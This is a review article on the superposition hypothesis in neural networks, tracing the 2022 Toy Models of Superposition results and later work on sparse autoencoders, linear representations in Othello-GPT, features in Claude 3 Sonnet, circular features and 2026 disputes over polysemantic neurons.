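# How the conjectures of Toy Models of Superposition (2022) have held up

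## What the 2022 paper showed in small networks and conjectured about large ones

In neural networks, superposition means storing more features than the network has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic". The idea matters most in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers examine a network's internal numbers to work out what it computes.

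*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in networks small enough for a person to read every weight. The group, from Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, conjectured that it also occurs in large networks. They linked it to neurons with several unrelated meanings, abrupt changes in what a network stores, and adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly in ways that make a network fail. They were motivated by safety, because a list of every feature in a network would help to show that it will never deliberately deceive, and superposition makes such a list hard to draw up.

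### Features, directions and neurons

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called activations. A list of m numbers is a point, or vector, in m-dimensional space.

Elhage and colleagues did not settle on a definition of a feature. "Any function of the input" seemed too loose to them, since it makes a blend of cat and car as good a feature as cat alone. "Any concept that people understand" seemed too narrow, because a network that predicts protein structures might rely on a chemical pattern nobody understands yet. They wrote with a third definition in mind, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

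*Toy Models of Superposition* also assumes that representations are linear, meaning that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If features 1 and 2 have directions W₁ and W₂ and are active with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Linear representations would also be useful to a network because most of its arithmetic is linear, so a later neuron can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction.

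In some layers, individual coordinates have no special significance. One example is the residual stream of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The residual stream is the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Rotating that whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would not change the network's behaviour. A feed-forward layer (MLP) is different because it applies an activation function to each coordinate separately. This makes features more likely to align with individual coordinates, and Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates of this kind.

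Some neurons correspond to a single feature, and researchers call them monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated features. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an introductory article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one that responds to cats and to cars. It does not respond to snakes and ferrets, which it should if it were detecting a shared quality such as sleekness.

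*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed superposition as an explanation. A space of m dimensions can hold only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. Features that share dimensions interfere, so when one is active, the others appear slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning each is zero on most inputs, because few of them are then active together.

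Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two features each have their own neuron and their directions are both rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. The survey therefore defines superposition by the feature directions, which must overlap while still allowing some decoder to recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy.

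### The toy model

In a real network nobody knows the true features in advance. Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing them. Their input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature, and stands for the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. Each xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze this list through a hidden layer of only m numbers and rebuild it:

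h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU is an activation function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and the same matrix, transposed, does the reading out. The bias b shifts each output up or down. Training minimizes the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

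Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. Adapting earlier work on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues wrote the loss of the linear version, up to constants, as

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ||Wᵢ||²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is interference, which rises whenever two directions overlap, whether the overlap pushes an output up or down. Sparsity doesn't help, because making features rarer reduces the benefit and the interference in the same proportion. The best a linear network can do is principal component analysis, which keeps the m most important features at right angles and discards the rest. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) also explains this.

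The ReLU breaks this balance. Suppose only feature i is active. Every other output j should be zero, but the ReLU receives Wⱼ·Wᵢxᵢ + bⱼ. If that number is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero, so negative interference causes no error. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, though it lowers the outputs of active features. Most of the remaining error comes from inputs on which several features are active, and sparsity makes those inputs rare.

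Training produced this kind of solution. With five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions, a network trained on dense inputs stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the others. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions showed the same progression.

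### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and a single hidden dimension, and it is easy to work out by hand. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S.

One option is to store both features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. The hidden number is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, the output is exact. If both are active, the output for the smaller value is zero and the output for the larger is too low by the smaller value, so the total squared error is twice the square of the smaller value. For two independent values drawn uniformly from [0, 1], the square of the smaller averages 1/6, so the error averages 1/3. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

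The alternative is to store one feature perfectly, with W = [1, 0], and use the bias to set the other output to its mean, p/2. The loss is then the variance of the missing feature, p/3 − p²/4, which matches the general formula Guo and colleagues derive for an unrepresented feature.

| Chance p that a feature is active | Loss, both stored | Loss, one stored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
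| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.078 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |

Superposition, which stores both features, has the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1 its loss is about a ninth of the loss from storing one. The two loss curves cross at 4/7 with different slopes, about 0.38 for storing both and 0.05 for storing one. The lower of the two losses therefore has a kink there, and the better set of weights switches abruptly from [1, −1] to [1, 0]. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, using "phase change" loosely for any discontinuous switch. In physics the term strictly refers to a discontinuity that appears as a system becomes infinitely large.

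The exact threshold depends on the setup. Shi and colleagues work the same example with features that are simply on or off, and with the dropped feature read as zero. Storing both features then gives an error of 2p² and storing one gives an error of p, so the two are equal at p = 1/2. In both versions, the error from sharing shrinks in proportion to p², while the error from dropping a feature shrinks only in proportion to p, so sharing gives the lower error once features are rare enough. The survey also shows that this result depends heavily on the ReLU. In the on/off version, the best linear readout of the shared dimension explains only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

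Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off in a phase diagram. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1, varied the importance of the extra feature from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often both were active, from always to one input in a hundred. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The diagram has three regions with abrupt boundaries, in which the network does not represent the extra feature, stores it in superposition, or gives it the whole dimension. A second diagram, calculated from the losses of the hand-picked solutions, also showed abrupt boundaries, as did the experiment with three features in two dimensions.

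Outside researchers replicated these results before publication, and their comments appear with the paper. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, reproduced the diagrams and found that they look quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, and found a solution missing from the original analysis. When features are dense and both are important, the best weights can both be near 1/√2, so that the hidden number blends the two features. In the example above, this blend has a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as storing one feature and guessing the mean of the other. McGrath also found that the best weights change smoothly with sparsity in part of the diagram, but appear to jump between the blend and the antipodal pair.

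### Fractions of a dimension

With many features and many dimensions, it helps to ask how much room each feature gets. Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ||Wᵢ||² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature. The denominator projects every feature, including i itself, onto i's direction, and so counts how many features share it. A feature with a direction to itself has D = 1.

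In an antipodal pair, each feature projects fully onto the other's line, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each vector is 72 degrees from two of the others and 144 degrees from the remaining two. The squared cosines are about 0.095 and 0.655, so the denominator is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5 and D = 2/5. The five dimensionalities add up to 2, the number of dimensions the pentagon occupies. In general, the dimensionalities can never add up to more than m. Shi and colleagues point out that D is the same as the "capacity" that Adam Scherlis and colleagues used in 2022 in a related toy model.

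The main experiment on geometry used 400 features of equal importance and 30 hidden dimensions. As sparsity increased, the average number of dimensions per feature plateaued at 1 and again at 1/2, rather than falling smoothly as the researchers had expected. At the second plateau, nearly all the stored features were in antipodal pairs. Plotting each feature separately revealed more such levels, with dimensionalities clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8. These are the values for a tetrahedron, a triangle, an antipodal pair, a pentagon and a square antiprism (eight points, arranged like a cube with one face twisted).

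Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem, a classic puzzle about spreading mutually repelling points over a sphere. The resemblance comes from the loss. Suppose a fixed number of equally important features have length 1, the rest have length 0, and the biases are zero. On inputs with one active feature, the benefit of representing features is then constant, so minimizing the loss means arranging the features as points on a sphere with as little interference as possible.

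The features in the 30-dimensional space form many small polytopes rather than one large one. These polytopes lie in subspaces at right angles to one another, so they don't interfere. For example, five points in three dimensions form a triangle and an antipodal pair, which gives three features a dimensionality of 2/3 and two a dimensionality of 1/2, whereas a uniform shape would give all five 3/5. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) later gave theoretical support to part of this geometry. They derived a closed formula for the toy model's loss and found that, with two hidden dimensions, regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero.

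The neat shapes depend on identical, independent features. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the pentagon's five features rarer than the others, the pentagon stretched. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer, the best solution switched to two pairs of opposite features and dropped the rare one. Features that tend to occur together ended up at right angles where there was room and side by side where there was not, and when space was tighter still, they merged into one direction. Features that never occur together ended up opposite each other. Real features surely differ in frequency and are correlated, so these distortions may be a better guide to large networks than the perfect polytopes.

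### Computing with shared neurons

The models described so far have no activation function in the hidden layer, so no coordinate is special. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to that layer. With 10 features and 5 neurons, every neuron was monosemantic when features were active at least half the time, and every neuron was polysemantic when they were active less than about 8% of the time. In between, both kinds appeared in the same network. But the extra ReLU was not useful for this task, and training tended to produce networks that bypassed its effect.

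They therefore chose a task that needs the hidden ReLU: computing the absolute value of each feature. Inputs now range from −1 to 1, and the reading and writing weights are separate:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y' = ReLU(W₂h + b)

The obvious circuit for computing absolute values uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with 40 neurons could handle 20 features this way. Elhage and colleagues gave such a network 100 features, each 20% less important than the one before.

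When features were active on 30% of inputs or more, each neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons began to mix features slightly. At 1%, many neurons still represented one feature but some were highly polysemantic, and the single-feature neurons tended to represent the most important features. At 0.1%, all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic. The outputs were still useful approximations, so the network was computing with features in superposition as well as storing them.

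Toy Models of Superposition traced part of the mechanism in one network. For example, a neuron might read feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and write to their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. If A equals 1, the neuron's value is 2, so it sends the correct 1 to A's output but also an unwanted 4 to B's. If B equals −1, the neuron's value is 1/2, so it sends the correct 1 to B's output and only 1/4 to A's. Nearly all the interference is therefore from A to B. Another neuron strongly inhibits B's output exactly when A would disturb it, and the final ReLU clips the resulting negative number to zero.

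It is hard to tell from the experiment how much extra computation superposition allows. Changing the sparsity changes the task, so the losses of networks with more and less superposition are not comparable. Elhage and colleagues left open whether absolute value is typical of what networks can compute in superposition or a lucky choice.

### The conjectures about real networks

Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from these results that a trained network is, in some sense, a noisy simulation of a much larger and sparser network in which each feature has its own neuron. They supported this indirectly, by listing ways in which the toy models agree with what researchers had seen in real networks. Polysemantic neurons exist, often in the same layer as neurons that respond to a single feature, and they become more common in the later layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. The first feed-forward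 layer of a transformer is extremely polysemantic, which is consistent with the toy models if the layer distinguishes rare readings of the same word fragment, such as "die" in English and in German.

All of this only shows agreement with existing observations. Toy Models of Superposition had no statistical test for superposition in a real network and listed this among its open questions. Other open questions were how realistic the toy models are, how many features a network should be expected to hold, and whether superposition would fade with scale. One way to look for answers was to search for the feature directions after training. Researchers later tried this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions.

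The authors did not hold all their conjectures with equal confidence.

| Conjecture about real networks | Basis in the toy models | The authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| They store features in superposition | Storage experiments | Likely to generalize |
| They mix monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, with more mixing for sparser features | Networks with a ReLU hidden layer | Likely to generalize |
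| Superposition contributes to adversarial examples | Attacks on the storage model | "Perhaps" likely to generalize |
| They compute with features in superposition | Absolute-value network | Believed, but with its extent left open |
| Every network may have a regime free of superposition | Sharp boundaries in the phase diagrams | Suggested as a cause for hope |
| Features form regular geometric shapes | Run with 400 features | Much more uncertain |
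| Smooth-looking training consists of many small jumps | Training curves of toy models | Much more uncertain |

The polytopes are the most striking result in the paper, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that this geometric structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly a quirk of their model. They pursued it because, if any of it did carry over to real networks, it would help a great deal in understanding their representations.

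## How many features language models store and how they are arranged

The conjecture that large networks use superposition depends on their representations being linear. Researchers ran an early test of that assumption on a network trained on a board game. They needed a new tool to look for more feature directions than dimensions.

### The Othello prediction

In Othello, two players place black and white pieces on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing pieces it encloses. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict legal next moves in random legal games written as lists of moves. It never received the board itself. They then trained probes, small models that predict a property from activations, to recover the board from Othello-GPT's activations. A linear probe, which can only measure how far the activations point along fixed directions, was wrong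 about whether a square was black, white or empty 20.4% of the time, compared with 1.7% for a probe with a hidden layer. When the researchers edited the activations until the second probe's output matched a different board, Othello-GPT predicted moves that were legal on the new board. It seemed to be using features that it did not store as directions.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda recounts the disagreement that followed. Chris Olah predicted that the non-linear probe was doing its own calculations on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both the Othello paper and *Toy Models of Superposition*, thought the representation was truly non-linear.

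Nanda found that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly. The model plays both sides, and it represents a square as holding "my colour" or "the opponent's colour", relative to whoever moves next. A black piece therefore pushes the activations one way on black's turns and the opposite way on white's turns, and these pushes cancel out for a linear probe trained to detect "black" across all turns. A non-linear probe can combine the piece's relative colour with whose turn it is, and Nanda suspected that the original non-linear probe had learned to do this.

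Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this systematically with linear probes. Probes for black and white reached 75% accuracy at best, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6%. They also edited the network's internal representation of the board by adding a single vector at each layer, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors over 1,000 test cases, compared with 0.12 for the original, more elaborate editing method and 2.72 with no edit. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear representation of the board, and editing it at certain layers affected the network's moves.

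Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* called the exchange perhaps the strongest evidence yet for linear representations, because the prediction had gone against the evidence available at the time. Othello is much simpler than language, though, and the result doesn't bear on superposition, because the 192 directions (three for each of 64 squares) fit easily into the network's 512 dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

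If a language model stores more features than it has dimensions, each of its activation vectors is a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. Finding that list is called dictionary learning. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the language model's activations.

The autoencoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each entry i in its dictionary:

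fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

This step is the encoder. The weights eᵢ and the bias cᵢ determine when entry i is active. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the active entries, each of which has a direction dᵢ:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

L = ||x − x̂||² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ||dᵢ||

Suppose the dictionary has directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, and the activation vector is (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the vector exactly from the first two directions, with strengths 0.6 and 0.8, or from the third alone, with strength 1. The strengths add up to 1.4 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for the single direction. The penalty also causes shrinkage, which means the autoencoder gives features too low a strength. If only the third direction is active, with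 strength f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2 instead of the correct value of 1.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that superposition is useful only when features are sparse, so a search for sparse combinations of directions may recover them. More powerful dictionary learning methods exist, but in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) worried that these could extract features the language model cannot read. A sparse autoencoder is built much like a feed-forward layer, so it should have a similar ability to read features.

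### Features in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 in detail. They set aside 168 features that were never active on 100 million examples and 292 that were extremely rare. That left 3,636, or about seven per neuron.

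One of these features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature is active, and 98% of the text on which it is strongly active. The feature's direction is spread over many neurons, and the neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start and found a feature in it whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature.

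To check that such features were typical, one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 ranges of activity, from weak to strong, across 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, while 0 meant that Jermyn could not even guess what the item represented. The sample was small and the rater was an author, but automated ratings by Anthropic's model Claude also favoured the features.

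The features accounted for much of what the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. With the largest dictionary and a weaker penalty, it kept 94.5%.

Larger dictionaries also divided features into finer ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that decoded to ordinary text.

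### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, by training three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

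| Dictionary size | Features never active in a test on 10 million tokens | Live features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

Many of the features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Another responded to errors in computer code, from misspelled variables to division by zero, but not to misspellings in English prose.

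Templeton and colleagues used steering to test what such features do, which means they fixed a feature at a chosen strength while the model ran. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned up the code-error feature, it produced an error message for code that had no error. When they pushed the same feature far below zero on code with a bug, it gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. The autoencoder's training does not use the model's output, so effects like these are evidence that the model uses the directions.

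Even the largest dictionary seemed incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that appeared more often in text were more likely to have a feature, and the chance passed 50% at a frequency of roughly one in N tokens, where N is the number of live features. By that rule, finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that their list of features was orders of magnitude short of complete, and that completing it with existing methods would take more computing power than training Claude had.

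### Why nobody has a count

The dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has twelve million live features, far more than the number of dimensions in any known residual stream, though Anthropic does not publish the model's size. But researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so a large dictionary is not evidence that the model has equally many features. Adding directions to a dictionary generally allows a more accurate or sparser reconstruction, whatever structure the activations have.

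To test how much an autoencoder would find in a network that had learned nothing, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on its activations. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. The features they had found in the original model therefore reflect something it learned, but the control does not establish how many distinct things it learned.

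Anthropic's team had hoped to find the right number of features directly. In experiments with artificial data, they measured how much information it took to describe a dictionary and its activations. The trade-off between description length and accuracy was best when the dictionary had exactly as many entries as there were true features. A similar optimum in a real model would have been strong evidence for a definite set of features. But when Bricken and colleagues tried this kind of measure on their language model, it did not generally agree with how interpretable or sparse the features were, and they dropped it.

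Feature splitting makes counting even harder. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which small dictionaries summarize and larger ones approximate more closely. If so, the eleven San Francisco features would be closer to that set than the single one. But the finer features may only be slices of a broader one. The missing boroughs are also ambiguous, because a model can represent a concept by combining others. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are together enough to identify New York City.

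The evidence that language models use superposition is therefore much stronger than any estimate of how many features they store. The dictionaries contain many more directions than the layers have dimensions, and the directions that researchers examined closely have understandable meanings and predictable effects. So far, researchers have found more features with larger dictionaries and have not reached an upper limit.

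### Olah's revised list of problems

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Olah wrote that a year earlier superposition would have been the most important open problem in mechanistic interpretability, but that there had since been very significant progress on it. Olah named five further hurdles: features still missing from the dictionaries, features spread over several layers, superposition in attention heads, interference between weights, and the number of features and connections to understand. These largely matched the obstacles that Templeton and colleagues had described two months before.

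Olah compared the missing features to dark matter. The largest dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about street intersections and small coffee shops. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model might hold a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, most of them very rare. Olah thought it might be practically impossible to find features below some level of rarity.

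Several of the other hurdles are themselves forms of superposition, so the problem had grown in some respects while easing in others. One form occurs across attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. In a 2023 toy experiment, Anthropic trained small transformers on more incompatible patterns than the models had heads, and the models spread each pattern over at least two heads. In 2025 Anthropic reported significant evidence of the same thing in real language models, along with attention representations that extend across layers.

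### Whether larger models need it less

Elhage and colleagues left open whether larger models, which have more dimensions, would rely less on superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) addresses this question with a toy model and measurements of the vectors that real models assign to tokens. Tokens are easy to count, unlike features, and a typical vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions.

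In weak superposition, a model represents only the most frequent items, without interference, and ignores the rest. In strong superposition, it represents all of them with overlapping vectors. The study found strong superposition in four families of open language models.

The measured overlaps shrink as models grow, at the rate expected for random directions. If a unit vector points in a random direction in m dimensions, the squares of its m coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/m. Its squared overlap with any other unit vector therefore also averages 1/m, and doubling the width halves this interference. This is a possible explanation for why larger models predict text better, because in the strong regime of the toy model the loss is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions.

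Superposition therefore persists as these models grow, while each pair of vectors interferes less. This is the clearest evidence on the question so far, though it concerns tokens. No one yet knows how the number of more abstract features grows with model size.

### Clusters in place of polytopes

The regular polytopes were fragile even in the toy models. In May 2023 Tom Henighan and Olah reported that the shapes depended on how many features competed for each dimension and how long training lasted. In some settings, the shapes were regular only with more competing features and longer training. Henighan and Olah were puzzled about why features that the network ends up ignoring would affect how it arranges the others.

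In real language models, Bricken and colleagues found clusters of features with related meanings, as did Templeton and colleagues. Neither group reported regular polytopes. The closest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park are farther away, and features for tourist attractions in other regions, such as the Isle of Skye, are farther still. When a feature splits in a larger dictionary, the more specific features lie close to the original.

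The toy models had also put features side by side when they often occurred together and there were too few dimensions. Bricken and colleagues proposed another reason for features to have similar directions, which the toy models lack. Similar directions produce similar predictions, so they would be useful for features that should affect the model's predictions in similar ways. For instance, several features might respond to full stops in different contexts, but all should make a space and a capital letter more likely next. Bricken and colleagues concluded that superposition in real models is denser and more structured than in the 2022 experiments.

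### Circles and curves

Some of these clusters may be single features with more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such features from groups of one-dimensional ones. It calls a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or that never occur together, such as different breeds of dog. Points on a circle don't split in either way, because one coordinate limits what the other can be and both are usually nonzero.

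A sparse autoencoder cannot represent a circular feature with a single direction. It tends to learn many directions around the circle, each covering a short arc, because if it used only two, both would be active almost all the time, which the sparsity penalty discourages. One circular feature can therefore appear as many entries in the autoencoder's dictionary.

Engels and colleagues used this to search for circles. They grouped dictionary entries with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In the language model GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model. They then intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models use them to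 answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

A revised superposition hypothesis holds that each feature can occupy a small subspace of its own instead of a single direction, and that these subspaces are nearly at right angles to one another.

Olah accepted much of this in Anthropic's July 2024 update, and wrote that Toy Models of Superposition had confused two claims: that every feature is one-dimensional, and that features combine linearly, so that several active features add together and a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction. Olah considered the second much more important, since most interpretability methods would still work if the first were false. Olah also suggested testing for a true multidimensional feature by checking whether a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be evidence of a continuous curve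 rather than seven separate features.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ran tests of this kind on three language models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each day of the week, fitted a smooth ring through the seven averages, and moved an activation around the ring in equal steps. When they did this near the start of the network, the model's behaviour changed little near each day's average and quickly in between. When they moved the activation close to the output instead, the behaviour changed more smoothly.

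Times of day did not fill the gaps between weekdays either. Early and late hours shifted a day's representation towards its neighbours, as Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3 of the 44 to 60 degrees that separate neighbouring days. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as far. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the representation along the ring barely changed the model's predicted hour. Moving it in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. In about 33,000 excerpts of web text, the weekdays stayed in seven clusters.

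Gupta and colleagues dispute only that the points between the days represent anything in the model, not that the days form a circle. They tested a single concept, whose values are already discrete. Researchers have reported a helix for numbers and curved arrangements for colours, and some of those may turn out to be continuous. For weekdays, the evidence now favours seven separate states. This is closer to the discrete features of the 2022 toy models than the circle first suggested, although the toy models' features were independent and had no order like that of the days.

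## Whether superposition explains neurons with several meanings

Researchers turned to dictionaries of directions because individual neurons were hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues conjectured that neurons respond to several unrelated features because networks compute with more features than they have neurons. If so, the features that share a neuron need not be related, because many ways of sharing work about equally well. Researchers would then have to separate the features before they could study anything else. In late 2026 several groups disputed this explanation.

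### The original evidence

Much of the evidence came from InceptionV1, which Google built in 2014. Polysemantic neurons become more common in its later layers, and researchers found almost none of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. This would make sense if later layers represent more features and rarer ones, such as individual dog breeds. In 2022 Anthropic described polysemantic neurons as an especially severe problem in transformer language models and a major obstacle to understanding their feed-forward layers. Neurons in the first feed-forward layer were extreme cases even among these.

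*Zoom In* had also presented an apparent example of superposition. In 2019 Olah and Nick Cammarata found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the feature in a combination of those neurons, and that later neurons could recover it.

None of this evidence could rule out other causes of polysemantic neurons, such as the rotated directions in Shi and colleagues' counterexample.

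### InceptionV1 revisited

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects the superposition explanation he helped to introduce. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and blames the messy late layers of InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools for examining neurons.

He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes developed since then to help deep layers learn. He could now easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer. If a shortage of room had made the original neurons polysemantic, the retrained ones should have been polysemantic too, because the network was no larger.

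Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, whereas the superposition account implies that they should have mixed more unrelated features. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds. The 2022 toy model could not have shown this, because its features were independent and did not belong to broader categories.

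Cammarata has also reconsidered the best-known examples of superposition. He found no later neurons that recover the supposed car signal from the dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, he now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape they share. The neuron doesn't respond to snakes or ferrets, which rules out sleekness as the shared quality but not a V shape.

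The retraining is strong evidence against superposition as the cause of neurons with several meanings in InceptionV1, although "easily interpretable" is Cammarata's own judgement. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that, in the image classifier AlexNet, explanations based on neurons are less complete and less interpretable than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This result is compatible with Cammarata's account, because AlexNet is older than InceptionV1 and lacks the later improvements.

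### What a neuron reads and what it writes

In most recent language models, a feed-forward neuron computes its activation a from the residual stream x with two sets of weights, g and u:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU, and here it works as a gate. If g·x is 4, the first factor is about 3.9, so the activation is about 7.9 when u·x is 2 and about −7.9 when u·x is −2. If g·x is −4, the first factor is about −0.07, so the activation is close to zero in both cases. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where the vector w is the same for every input.

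A strong positive activation therefore pushes the residual stream along w, and a strong negative one pushes it the opposite way. Cammarata calls these two sides of a neuron its poles and counts them separately because different inputs can trigger each one.

A neuron can look polysemantic because it activates on a wide range of inputs, yet have only one effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes one such neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. It promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel and in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automated description of the inputs that activate it did not mention John.

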